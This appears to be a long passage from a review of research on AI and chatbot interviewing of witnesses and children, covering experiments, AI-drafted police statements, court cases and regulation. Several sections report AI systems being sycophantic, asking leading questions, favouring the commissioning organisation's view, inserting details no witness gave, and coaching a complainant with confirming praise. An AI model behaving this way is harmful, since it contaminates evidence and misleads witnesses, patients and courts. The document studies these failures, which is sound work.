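Interviewers generally know how they should question people. The practitioners who spoke to Morlat and Alison favoured open questions, and said limited time was one reason people fall back on closed ones. Courses alone rarely change how interviewers ask questions. After one- and two-week seminars in the 1990s, trainees could explain how to question a child, but in practice interviews they questioned children just as they had before.

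Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues (2002), in *Is Ongoing Feedback Necessary to Maintain The Quality of Investigative Interviews*, followed eight experienced police officers in the western United States who took a five-day course in the NICHD protocol. For about a year after the course, the officers received written comments on every interview and attended a training session every four to eight weeks. Lamb and colleagues compared 37 interviews from that year with 37 similar ones from the six months after this support ended. Invitations fell from 34% of prompts to 20%, option-posing questions rose from 24% to 33%, and suggestive questions rose from 7% to 11%. The children gave an average of 137 relevant details, down from 211. The group was small, but all five officers who had conducted more than one interview in each period used proportionally fewer invitations after the feedback stopped.

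Experience does not solve the problem either. *The relationship between investigative interviewing experience and open-ended question usage* reports that more experienced interviewers did worse after training and improved less, probably because they had to unlearn years of practice with specific questions. *Difficulties translating research on forensic interview practices to practitioners* concludes that interviewers improve reliably only when training is spread over time in several modules, with repeated feedback. Few agencies can pay for that indefinitely, especially when the job is stressful and staff turnover is high.

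A scripted machine doesn't need refresher training, because it asks its thousandth witness the same questions as its first. When its developers correct a bad question, the correction applies to every later interview. The consistency that makes a sycophantic chatbot dangerous would then help the witness. The argument is weaker for language models, which can phrase a question differently each time and may behave differently after an update.

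### Fatigue and expectation

Human interviewers get tired, lose concentration and forget what a witness said ten minutes earlier. Sun and colleagues give this as a reason to try a language model. The argument is plausible, but they also note that researchers have hardly studied how such lapses affect the questions interviewers ask.

There is better evidence that impatience and expectations affect how people interview. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting Victim and Witness Statement*, cite research in which interviewers waited an average of only two to ten seconds before interrupting a witness's free account. They also cite work on investigators who suspect deceit and ask questions designed to confirm it. These habits are hard to break because interviewers in real cases seldom learn which answers were false, so they seldom find out which questions produced false answers.

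People may also take suggestions from a person more readily than from a machine. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013) showed 101 people a slideshow of a crime, then had either a person or a small humanoid robot interview them, with or without misleading details. According to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013), a hidden operator controlled the robot, both interviewers used identical scripts, and misleading questions from a person cut recall accuracy by 40%. The same questions from the robot had no detectable effect.

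This result needs more evidence. The misleading details had an effect of 0.83 standard deviations when they came from a person, and the published test result implies an effect of about 0.10 when they came from the robot. With roughly 24 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between those effects runs from about −0.1 to 1.5, so the robot may have been much less misleading than the person or just as misleading.

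Buchanan (2017), in *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers*, looked for an explanation in a later study with children, which had produced the same pattern even though the interviewers followed the NICHD protocol. The human interviewer gave more affirmation and nonverbal encouragement than the robot, and also brought in prior knowledge, which the protocol forbids. On this account, the robot did less harm because it was worse at conversation, so a fluent language model would lose that advantage. Even a mechanical manner does not guarantee safety, since Chan and colleagues' scripted chatbot produced more false memories than no interview did.

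### Memory fades while a witness waits

A formal interview may take place hours, months or years after the event. Minhas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people interviewed three weeks after a staged incident recalled about 43% fewer details than people interviewed immediately. In the meantime, the witness may pick up false details by talking to relatives or reading about the case.

Recalling an event soon afterwards can help to stabilise the memory, and it produces a record before other people have had much chance to influence what the witness remembers. Police in England and Wales already have a protocol for taking a quick "initial account" at or near the scene. But an officer may not be available, particularly when there are many witnesses, and a full cognitive interview takes a long time. A chatbot can take accounts from a hundred people at once, within minutes and at night.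 For a witness who would otherwise wait three weeks, it need only be better than no early interview, provided that it does not contaminate the account the witness later gives to an officer.

### A cognitive interview by chatbot

Minhas and colleagues tested a chatbot based on the cognitive interview. It asked a mostly fixed sequence of questions, but it also picked out important words from an answer and turned them into a cued invitation, such as "You mentioned an office. Please describe." The software was not a large language model and could not compose its own replies.

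In the online experiment, participants watched a video of 1 minute 45 seconds in which a man presses a colleague for a date and hints that he could help her get promoted. After a short unrelated task, they described the incident as if it had happened to them. Minhas and colleagues analysed reports from 127 adults, who had each used one of four tools. The free-recall tool asked for everything in a single open question. The questionnaire added a list of general follow-up questions, and the basic chatbot presented the same questions one at a time. The full chatbot replaced the general follow-ups with ones based on the person's own words.

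| Tool tested by Minhas and colleagues | Correct items | Descriptive details among them | Incorrect items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Basic chatbot | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Full chatbot | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

The full chatbot collected the most correct items, but only its lead over free recall was statistically significant in the standard tests. It had a clear advantage in descriptive details, such as what a person or a room looked like, collecting about twice as many as the questionnaire or the basic chatbot. These details account for its whole lead over the basic chatbot, which did better on the items that Minhas and colleagues call facts. Follow-up questions based on a witness's own words seem to add detail to what the witness has already mentioned, while general questions bring out things the witness has left out.

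The extra detail did not reduce accuracy. On these averages, about 92% of the items people reported to the full chatbot were correct, the same as with free recall, compared with 87% for the questionnaire. That is a good result for follow-up questions, which often bring out more errors along with more information.

The experiment had no human interviewer, so it cannot show that the chatbot questions people better than a person does. The participants were adults who had watched a mild scene minutes earlier. Minhas and colleagues excluded 33 people who misunderstood the task or answered the first question with a single sentence, but real witnesses who say very little are among those an interviewer most needs to help. The company All Turtles funded the work on behalf of Spot, a commercial chatbot for reporting harassment, and one of the three researchers co-created Spot. The researchers disclosed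 this and registered their plan in advance.

### The ChatCharlie experiment

Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, compared a chatbot with a person and tested the argument about delay. Their chatbot, ChatCharlie, also works from a script. It asks questions modelled on the police protocol for initial accounts, and witnesses type their answers.

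Ninety adults watched a one-minute video of two people robbing a shop. Within ten minutes, 30 of them gave an initial account to an interviewer in person, 30 gave one to ChatCharlie, and 30 gave none. A week later, Adam interviewed everyone in person using the same detailed script.

In that second interview, people who had used ChatCharlie recalled an average of 56.7 correct details out of a possible 111. Those who had first spoken to a person recalled 52.5, and those who had given no early account recalled 38.2. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance (P = 0.26), but both clearly did better than the third. They were also more accurate, with about 89% of details correct in the chatbot group and 90% in the in-person group, compared with 85% in the group with no early account.

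Most of the benefit probably came from recalling the event early, which both groups did. The experiment therefore supports using a chatbot when no officer is free, but gives little reason to prefer a chatbot to an officer. It also does not show whether ChatCharlie's questions mattered, because no group typed an account of the event into a blank box without being questioned.

The results on errors are less clear. In the second interview, the chatbot group got 6.6 details wrong on average, against 4.4 for the in-person group and 6.0 for the group with no early account. Dando and Adam write that both kinds of early account reduced the number of details people invented. But in their own table of averages, the group with no early account invented the fewest details, at 0.73, against 0.87 for the chatbot group and 1.63 for the in-person group. The accuracy percentages fit the table, so their claim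 is doubtful.

People who gave their first account in person were more confident immediately afterwards than ChatCharlie's users (3.47 against 2.80 on a five-point scale), although the two groups recalled similar amounts. Dando and Adam suggest that a friendly interviewer may have raised the in-person group's confidence. This would be similar to the effect of praise on line-up witnesses, but milder, and the machine's lack of warmth may have been an advantage here. Confidence did not predict accuracy at either interview.

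An early account can also do harm in ways the experiment did not examine. Recalling some details can make related ones harder to remember, and describing a culprit's face can sometimes make it harder to recognise in a line-up. The participants also received no false information during the week, so the results cannot show whether an early account protects a witness from later suggestion.

### ChatGPT and untrained adults with 78 children

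Of the three experiments, Sun and colleagues' is the closest to the situation that worries critics, because it used a language model and vulnerable interviewees. They showed each of 78 children, aged six to eight, one of six short films of a man and a child together. The films included taking photographs and physical contact, which could suggest abuse in another setting. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) supplied the questions for 40 of the children, and 38 university students without interview training each questioned one of the others. In nearly identical instructions, the model and the students were warned about leading questions and told to use only open ones.

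On a video call, an assistant typed each child's answers into ChatGPT and read its next question aloud. The children therefore heard a human voice, and of the 36 who gave usable answers when asked afterwards, 22 thought a person had made up the questions.

| Average per interview in the experiment by Sun and colleagues | ChatGPT | Untrained adults |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.9 | 23.0 |
| Share of recommended questions | 29% | 27% |
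| Different correct details | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Different correct details per question | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| False details | 2.05 | 3.45 |

ChatGPT asked fewer than half as many questions, with about the same proportion of recommended ones. The children told it as many different correct details as they told the students, so each of its questions produced about twice as much. They also gave it fewer false details in total, but the number per question did not differ reliably. (The averages for false details are lower in another of the paper's tables, at 1.73 and 2.84, but the pattern is the same.)

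A shorter interview gives a child fewer chances to say something false, which is an advantage if the interviewer still gets the information. But this does not mean that ChatGPT's individual questions were safer. About 12% of the details the children reported to ChatGPT were false, counting repetitions, compared with 13% of those they reported to the students.

ChatGPT got more information per question partly because it wasted fewer questions. The students asked 81 questions that had nothing to do with the film and 52 that repeated earlier ones, compared with two and five from ChatGPT. Stopping early may also have raised ChatGPT's average, since the first few questions in an interview tend to bring out the most new information. Sun and colleagues observe that ChatGPT stopped soon after a child had provided some information and was less persistent than the students. The children reported only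 about a tenth of the details in the films to either kind of interviewer, and in a criminal case the missing details could matter.

Of ChatGPT's questions, 63% were closed and 29% were directive, such as a question about what the people had photographed. It asked only one fully open question in all 40 interviews, compared with 27 from the students. Some of its questions were also too long for a child. ChatGPT took an average of 8.6 seconds to respond, against 3.5 for the students, which may have helped by giving children more time to think.

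The students were an easy comparison for ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that many children first disclose abuse to teachers and others without forensic training. But when the police officers studied by Lamb and colleagues were receiving feedback, only 31% of their prompts were option-posing or suggestive. The two studies classified questions differently, so the comparison with ChatGPT's 63% is rough, but a well-supervised professional would probably have done much better than this model.

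GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six later models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4, but its interviews were about people's lives and values and did not test memory for a known event. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), 41% of a language model's questions invited elaboration, against 27% of clinicians' questions. With ten sessions by the model and six by clinicians, the margins of error overlap. The model also tended to ask two things at once. It committed to answers on topics that nobody had raised, and did so 2.5 times as often per session as clinicians. Nearly all of these guesses were correct, but a guess contaminates the record even if the interviewer never asked a leading question.

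### How these results fit with the contamination experiments

The Minhas chatbot and ChatCharlie both used open invitations, although ChatCharlie mixed them with closed questions. ChatGPT was told to use open questions but almost never did, so such questions cannot explain its results. The three systems were more alike in how they treated answers. None was instructed to confirm what people said or to add details. The Minhas chatbot thanked people for an answer whatever it contained, then asked for more.

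The findings are compatible because GPT-4 had the opposite instructions in the robbery experiment. An interviewer contaminates an account by adding details or expressing approval, and a machine that does neither can collect a good account. But a script can still contain its writer's assumptions. The example transcript from the Minhas chatbot includes the question "How did it affect your wellbeing after it happened?", which presupposes that the incident had an effect.

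Most of the evidence for machines comes from systems that could not be sycophantic. Two of the three chose from prepared questions, so they could not have flattered a witness or speculated about a weapon. The third was a language model, ChatGPT, but Sun and colleagues counted suggestive questions together with other closed ones and did not measure how it reacted to the children's answers. Their results therefore cannot show how often it led a child. Sun and colleagues propose that such a model suggest questions to a human interviewer, who would decide whether to ask them. Dando and Adam also do not want ChatCharlie to replace skilled professionals.

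## The case for keeping a person in charge of the interview

Sun and colleagues propose that a language model suggest questions and a person decide whether to ask them. Their proposal fits a wider view that AI can train interviewers, prompt them or write down what witnesses say, but a person should ask the questions and be accountable for them.

Milne and May argue for caution in policy because AI is entering police interviewing much faster than science-based methods did, and without acceptable scientific standards. Psychologists and police forces took decades to develop, test and adopt those methods, and the results are still imperfect. In 1992 John Baldwin studied more than 600 police interviews with suspects in England and Wales for the Home Office and found that officers routinely made assumptions and looked for confirmation. Milne's own evaluation nine years later still found serious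 deficits. In 2025 Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts in England and Wales proposed more AI in policing, including in interviews, and in June 2026 the government launched an AI centre to speed up its use across all 43 police forces.

Milne and May want AI tools to meet the standards of evidence that interview methods had to meet. They do not call for a ban, and they list chatbots that take initial accounts among the uses worth researching. A police force could therefore accept their argument and still use a chatbot to take initial accounts after successful trials. The best reason to keep a person in charge even then is that somebody has to answer for the questions in court.

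The demand for standards also applies to human interviewers. Few witnesses get a carefully validated interview, as the Norwegian officers' rare use of invitations showed, so a fair trial of an AI tool would compare it with ordinary practice.

### Child avatars for training interviewers

Training interviewers is the safest use of AI, because no witness is present to be harmed by a bad question. Interviewers need repeated practice with feedback, which few agencies can afford, and software that plays a child witness could provide it cheaply.

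Røed, Baugerud and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing questioning skills through child avatar chatbot training with feedback*, tested this with 30 university students. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 700 transcripts of practice interviews in which an actor played an abused child. The actor gave useful details when asked open questions, but only a brief "yes" or "no" to closed or leading ones. The chatbot learned to respond in a similar way, so students got more information by asking open questions.

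The students typed questions to a simulated six-year-old girl about alleged physical abuse, in four sessions of seven minutes each. All watched a 23-minute lecture after the first session. Twelve students also received feedback on their question types after the second and third sessions, and the fourth session took place a week later. The feedback group increased their use of open questions significantly more than the other 18 students, and asked more of them in every later session than in the first. But the feedback cannot have caused the increase in the second session, because it came afterwards. The lecture or the practice probably caused that increase. With groups this small, chance may explain part of the difference between the groups.

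Feedback also has to be accurate. The model sorted questions into open, cued and closed types, and its labels agreed well with those of human coders, with a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An earlier automatic system reached 0.49. But even accurate feedback can fail. Røed and colleagues cite a review of 131 studies on many kinds of task, in which feedback made performance worse in more than a third of cases.

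Baugerud, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers*, tested whether professionals treat such an avatar as they would a child. At a conference on child maltreatment, 68 people questioned an avatar for five to ten minutes, nearly all in virtual reality. They used much the same mix of questions as interviewers use with real children, and the avatar responded to most question types as children do. This makes the avatar a plausible training tool, but the study did not measure whether anyone's questioning improved.

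Some evidence suggests that the benefits of avatar training carry over to real interviews. Røed and colleagues cite a study in which professionals who trained on avatars with feedback asked more recommended questions in both simulated interviews and interviews with child witnesses. They also cite an online course that improved real interviews over the long term. In that course, trainees choose the best of four questions and a simple avatar gives a fixed answer. Both programmes used prepared answers, so this evidence comes from older avatars, not language models. Recommended questions can also include directives and short encouragements, so interviewers who ask more of them may not be using many more invitations.

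### AI-drafted statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire Constabulary, a police force north of London, piloted a tool called ADA that drafts witness statements for victims of domestic abuse. An officer interviews the victim by video call. The software transcribes the audio, then drafts a first-person statement in two or three minutes. The officer corrects the draft before the victim reads and signs it. Because the officer asks every question, the arrangement seems to keep a person in charge.

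Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the first version of ADA while the pilot was paused. They interviewed police staff, including three officers who had used the tool, and compared 14 AI drafts with eight statements written by officers. The material came from test transcripts and closed cases, so no live prosecution depended on it.

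The developers' error log recorded draft statements containing details that no victim had given. One draft described a woman of average height with brown hair, although the interview included no description of her. Another dated a threat to about 18:00 two weeks earlier, although the victim had not mentioned a time. A third added clear weather and an unobstructed view. Police statements often contain such details, so an officer may not notice that the software added them. The victim then reads them in a document that the police have already checked, and may accept them. This would contaminate the victim's account even if every interview question had been perfect. The developers found it easier to prevent these errors as the pilot went on.

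Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also print extracts from two statements based on the same interview, one by an officer and one by ADA. In the officer's version, the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call. In ADA's version, he took the phone and disconnected the call. The statements also give different reasons for an assault the next day. The officer wrote that the man became aggressive when the victim refused him money, while ADA wrote that he was angry because the victim had locked a phone. Officers also choose what to include and misremember details, so only the recording could show which version was right.

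The tool also influenced the interviews, although it asked no questions. One officer reordered questions to match the layout of a police statement. Another described steering victims to the relevant points instead of letting them "ramble on", which can cut short the free account that interview guidelines put first. ADA works only from sound, so officers also have to make sure that someone mentions any visible injury. One officer's example of how to do this began with the bruise and an open request to explain it, but ended with a leading question, "Is that from the offender?"

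Officers who no longer had to take notes could look at the victim and think about what to ask next, and an officer with dyslexia found it easier to build rapport. But the force's early figures suggested that ADA added 18.5 minutes of work per incident. Prosecutors may also have to disclose at least three earlier versions of documents per case so that the defence can see what changed.

Officers can also misuse a drafting tool deliberately. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe *R v Gibson*, decided that September. A police officer gave Microsoft's chatbot Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement on the crime's effects that would make a judge weep and bring the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and ruled that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. It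 also found that the statement had not increased the sentence, because the sentencing judge had relied only on facts the victim had really given.

### A fixed form without an interviewer

A witness can give an early account without a chatbot or an officer. The psychologists Lorraine Hope and Fiona Gabbert developed the Self-Administered Interview, a written form with instructions based on memory research. As in the cognitive interview, witnesses mentally return to the scene before they report what they remember. In 2019 the College of Policing recommended the form to officers who are first to respond to an incident.

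In June 2026 the University of Portsmouth (2026), where Hope works, announced a digital version on Kulpa, a platform for storing evidence. According to the announcement, more than a dozen studies have tested the form with over 1,200 participants. Witnesses who used it gave almost 50% more correct details than those who filled in a standard report form. In follow-up interviews weeks later, they recalled 31% more correct information than people who had not used it. These figures come from the developers and their commercial partner. The announcement does not give the number of incorrect details, so the figures do not show whether accuracy also improved.

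A fixed form cannot praise an answer or build on a witness's guess about a knife. Psychologists can check every question before a witness sees it, and a court can read the same questions afterwards. Wording still matters, since misleading questions in an online form doubled the rate of false memories in the robbery experiment. The Minhas chatbot obtained its extra descriptive detail by asking about things witnesses had just mentioned, which a fixed form cannot do. A form also requires reading and writing, so it will not suit young children or some people with cognitive disabilities.

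### The halted rape trial at Lewes Crown Court

Witnesses can also use chatbots without telling the police. *R v FGD* (2026), a Court of Appeal judgment, describes a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. In cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been at one point on the night in question. The complainant went home after court and put together screenshots of their movements, and the judge then ordered a full download of their phone. The download contained a summary of their account and 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, each with a suggested answer. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court.

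The trial judge decided this was coaching, which English law forbids, and halted the case because he thought a fair trial was impossible. On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. The complainant's main evidence was a police interview, recorded shortly after they first complained and apparently years before they used AI. Only their answers in cross-examination were in doubt, and a jury could compare those with the AI documents.

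The appeal judges also pointed out that witness coaching usually happens in private, whereas everything the AI had given this complainant was in writing. But the court did not know what the complainant had typed, so it could not tell which details in the suggested answers came from the complainant and which the AI had added. The defence did not even accept that an AI had written the documents.

The chatbot also expressed approval by promising to show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". This is confirmatory feedback, like the praise that made line-up witnesses more certain. Even a jury that reads the chatbot's words cannot correct for any confidence they gave the complainant. The Court of Appeal warned that all witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing their evidence with AI, and that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding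 what they say.

### What courts need from an interviewer

The early recorded interview saved the Lewes prosecution, so the quality of that recording matters. The record should contain every question in order, because a question about a push is suggestive only if the witness has not yet mentioned a push. If an AI tool took part, the record should also include its instructions, every suggestion it made and every change to its drafts. Software can save all this automatically, so the need for a complete record is no reason to prefer a person, provided that somebody keeps the files and the defence can see them.

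Courts also need someone they can question. A lawyer can ask an officer why she mentioned a knife, what she had read beforehand and whether she already believed the suspect was guilty, but cannot call a language model as a witness. Its developers can explain its instructions and run the interview again, but the model may produce different questions the second time, and any explanation it generates for the original question may not be the real reason. The need for someone to question is the best argument for keeping a person in charge, and it would remain even if machines asked better questions. The argument is weaker if the officer merely read the question from a screen, because she can then tell the court only that the software suggested it.

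In England and Wales, the official standard is *Achieving Best Evidence*, the Ministry of Justice's guidance on interviewing victims and witnesses. Interviewers following it build rapport and invite a free account before they ask specific questions, and they may have to justify in court any serious departure from it. Dolan and Hill explain that someone else may write a witness's statement, but it must accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must read or hear it before signing it as true.

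### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply in England, places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include police tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence and tools that help officials examine asylum applications. A chatbot that questioned asylum seekers about their claims would probably be high-risk, as would police software that judged whether a witness was reliable. A police chatbot that only recorded a person's account might not be, because the category does not cover every AI system used in law enforcement, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

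The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance and human oversight. They were due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require human oversight of an interview agent in either field.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Act exempts some systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, but not those that the public can use to report a crime. A victim who reports an assault to a chatbot should therefore be told that it is a chatbot, but a witness whom a police AI system later interviews may not have the same right.

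### Suggested questions and automation bias

When the oversight rules take effect, people who supervise high-risk systems will have to be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output rather than one's own judgement. Milne and May call this a documented risk in criminal investigations but give no figures. The bias matters most when software suggests questions during an interview, because the interviewer has only seconds to judge each one.

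Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, simulated such a tool with 17 people who had experience of research interviews. Each interviewed a researcher playing the interviewee. A second researcher, acting as co-interviewer, entered the answers into GPT-4o, received one to three possible follow-up questions and chose whether to ask one. The participants commented on these questions twice, first without knowing their source and then after learning that an AI had written them.

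Some participants worried that an interviewer watching a screen would seem uninterested, particularly to vulnerable people, whose trust is easily lost. Participants also disagreed about who would be to blame for a harmful question. One would accept responsibility for a model built specially for interviews, but thought mistakes by a general-purpose model were normal. A few expected AI to make fewer mistakes than people, especially if a person could step in. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the interviewer be able to approve, hold or skip each suggestion, and that the team record how it used them.

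An approval button helps only if the interviewer can recognise a bad question. Røed and colleagues cite a study of child interviewers who had difficulty telling open questions from closed ones despite extensive training. They also cite evidence that interviewers perform worse under high mental load, and a stream of suggestions could add to that load. The interviewer would have to listen to the child, read the suggested question and remember whether the child had already mentioned a detail in it, such as a push. While doing all this, the interviewer would find it easier to approve a fluent question than to compose a better one.

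A leading question suggested by a model may even do more harm when a person asks it. In the robot experiment by Bethel and colleagues, witnesses seemed to take suggestions more readily from a person than from a machine. If that difference is real, an officer who reads the question aloud gives it authority it would not have on a screen.

Removing the software would not solve the problem, because people often ask leading questions on their own. A good suggestion from the software could replace a worse question the officer was about to ask. Developers could instead have the officer write the question and the software warn her if it seems leading. The model Røed and colleagues tested could sort questions by type reasonably well, but a warning system would also have to track who first mentioned each detail.

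Whether live suggestions help depends on how often the model proposes leading questions and how often the interviewer rejects them. Zhang and colleagues measured neither rate. They asked GPT-4o to generate follow-up questions from the interviewee's answers but did not tell it to avoid leading ones.

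## Do language models ask leading questions without being told to?

A leading interviewer introduces new content, while a sycophantic interviewer agrees with what someone else has said. A language model can do either without the other. For example, a model that never flatters a witness might still ask whether the robber had a tattoo when the witness hasn't mentioned one. In published studies, models have done both without being told to mislead. Those studies do not show how often this happens with real witnesses, or whether human interviewers do it more.

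### How agreement becomes a leading question

Suppose a hospital chatbot asks an elderly patient how she fell, and she says, "I might have been a bit dizzy, I'm not sure." The chatbot replies that dizziness is very common before a fall, that she did well to remember it, and that people often feel the room spin when they stand up too fast. It then asks, "How long did the dizziness last before you fell?", and she says about a minute.

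The chatbot has confirmed a guess, elaborated on it and then presupposed it. Its last question leaves out her "might", so she has to accept the dizziness or contradict a chatbot that has just praised her for mentioning it. Her notes may record a minute of dizziness, and a doctor may change her blood pressure tablets even though she tripped on a rug.

Leading questions of this kind are hard to catch. A reviewer who checked only who first mentioned each detail would miss this one, because the patient brought up the dizziness herself. The reviewer would also have to check how sure she was and whether the chatbot's next question reflected her doubt.

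### Agreement with whoever commissions the interview

An interview agent can also be too agreeable towards the police force, hospital or company that wrote its instructions. If the instructions include that organisation's view of what happened, a model trained to be useful may ask questions that fit it. The model can therefore lead from its first question, before the interviewee has offered any guess. In the robbery experiment, GPT-4 confirmed false details because the researchers told it to. A police force is unlikely to give that instruction, but it might well paste in a summary of the case.

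In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 interview simulated children. The instructions told GPT-4 never to ask leading questions, but allowed it to use a summary of the case. One summary described Kohei, a four-year-old who had come home from a day with his father and mentioned "magic" and chopsticks in his bottom. GPT-4 asked whether Kohei had done anything special or new with his father that day. The question is mild, but it directs the child to the father and the day singled out in the summary. GPT-4 asked another child whether the teacher ever touched them during soccer. The published extract does not show whether that child had already mentioned touching, and if they had not, GPT-4 introduced the allegation itself.

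A proper test would give the same model two opposing summaries of the same case, one that blames the father and one that suggests an accident, and compare its questions. Järvilehto and colleagues gave GPT-4 only one summary for each child, so their study cannot separate the effect of the summary from how the model usually asks questions. None of the 2026 studies of AI interviewers described below varied the suggested explanation of the case either.

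The method for choosing questions can also reflect the commissioner's interests. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) built an interviewer for research on topics such as how AI is changing people's jobs. It aims to maximise a score, U = αC − βL + γE, where C is how fully the answers cover the researchers' list of topics, L is the burden of answering the questions, and E is how fully the answers cover relevant topics the interviewee raises. The researchers choose the weights α, β and γ. Every few turns, the software simulates several possible continuations of the conversation and recommends the direction with the best expected score.

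This formula does not penalize the interviewer for supplying the content of an answer. If the list for an abuse inquiry included touching by a teacher, naming the touching might be the quickest way to cover the topic. The E term works against this, because it rewards whatever the interviewee raises unprompted. Anugraha and colleagues point out that developers can add terms or constraints for other concerns. For forensic use, an obvious addition would be a penalty for each detail the interviewer introduces.

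### Written excerpts and child avatars

Järvilehto and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on two tasks and got nearly opposite results. The written task used 100 short excerpts from interviews with children in suspected abuse cases. Each excerpt ended with something the child had said, and participants wrote the next question. Sixty people with a background in psychology and 60 without one each did half of the excerpts. GPT-4 and Llama 2, a model that researchers can run on their own computers, each did every excerpt 30 times.

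GPT-4 did far better than the psychologists. Invitations made up 67.8% of GPT-4's questions and 5.4% of the psychologists', while option-posing questions made up 3.7% and 31.4%, respectively.

GPT-4 achieved this only with a second set of instructions. When it was given the same instructions as the human participants, 10.2% of its questions were invitations and 33.4% were option-posing. Järvilehto and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for the models, cutting the explanations and giving examples of good and bad questions. Llama 2 also improved, with its share of option-posing questions falling from 74.1% to 4.9%. The human participants had no second round and could not look back at their instructions while they worked. They also had no specialist training in interviewing child witnesses, although the trained Norwegian officers rarely used invitations either.

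Järvilehto and colleagues did not code for leading questions in the written task, because a coder often needs more context than a single question to recognise one. Some of GPT-4's invitations could therefore have introduced details the child had not mentioned.

In the live task, GPT-4 interviewed 16 child avatars for about ten minutes each. An assistant read its questions aloud, and software chose the avatar's answers using rules based on research with real children. Each avatar held nine true details, and non-recommended questions could make it give false ones. Järvilehto and colleagues compared GPT-4's interviews with 64 from earlier studies, in which Japanese students, psychologists and police officers questioned the same kind of avatar. Half of the human interviewers had received feedback on earlier practice interviews.

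| Average per interview in the avatar task | GPT-4 | Students without feedback | Students with feedback | Professionals without feedback | Professionals with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended questions | 8.69 | 8.13 | 9.81 | 12.25 | 18.75 |
| Non-recommended questions | 17.69 | 8.75 | 5.94 | 14.50 | 6.81 |
| True details obtained | 1.56 | 2.38 | 2.19 | 3.06 | 5.38 |
| False details obtained | 0.38 | 2.63 | 1.06 | 2.31 | 0.94 |

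GPT-4 asked about twice as many non-recommended questions as recommended ones, while the professionals with feedback did nearly the reverse. The professionals without feedback better represent ordinary practice, and the differences between their questions and GPT-4's could be due to chance.

GPT-4 obtained few false details partly because it obtained few details of any kind, since most of its interviews hardly touched on the suspected abuse. Not all of the 17.69 non-recommended questions were leading, because that category also includes questions that were repeated, irrelevant or too long for a child.

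### Why a live exchange can undo good questions

In the written task, a human interviewer had already brought the child to the subject, and each excerpt gave GPT-4 a fresh starting point. In a live interview, the model has to respond to answers that its own questions helped produce. When one avatar said it loved anime, GPT-4 asked what kind, and the conversation moved to the penguins in the film *Madagascar*. When another avatar answered "I don't know", GPT-4 reassured it that it did not have to talk, then changed the subject or ended the interview.

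Such mistakes affect every question that follows. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 90% chance of staying on the subject with each question and never returns once it has left. The chance that it is still on the subject after ten questions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A model could therefore write an excellent next question for most excerpts and still conduct a poor interview.

Järvilehto and colleagues suggest the cause is how developers train these models. The training rewards helpful responses to whatever a user brings up, but an interviewer has to pursue a subject that the other person may prefer to avoid. A model does little harm by following along when a child changes the subject from anime to penguins, but it would be dangerous to follow a child's guess about who hurt them as readily.

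Short answers may also push a live interviewer towards leading questions. A cued invitation refers back to something the child has said, and a child who has said only "yes" provides very little to refer to. The interviewer must then take the next detail from elsewhere, most obviously from the case summary.

Part of the gap between the tasks may come from the prompt rather than the live format. In the avatar interviews, GPT-4 worked from a different prompt, translated into Japanese, and the written task had shown how much its questions depended on the prompt. A better prompt might have improved the interviews too.

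The live result also rests on only 16 runs of a 2023 model. The avatar software classified GPT-4's questions, while people classified those of the human interviewers. When people rechecked a fifth of the questions the software had classified, they agreed with it 76.5% of the time, which is only moderate agreement (kappa = 0.45). But coding errors probably do not explain why GPT-4 did worse than the best group, the professionals with feedback. Even if every disagreement were a recommended question that the software had misclassified as not recommended, about 56% of GPT-4's questions would have been recommended, compared with 71% for those professionals.

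### How readily recent models agree

Researchers have tested newer models for sycophancy, but in a different role, responding to situations that users describe. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions far more often than people did. Their tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of cases.

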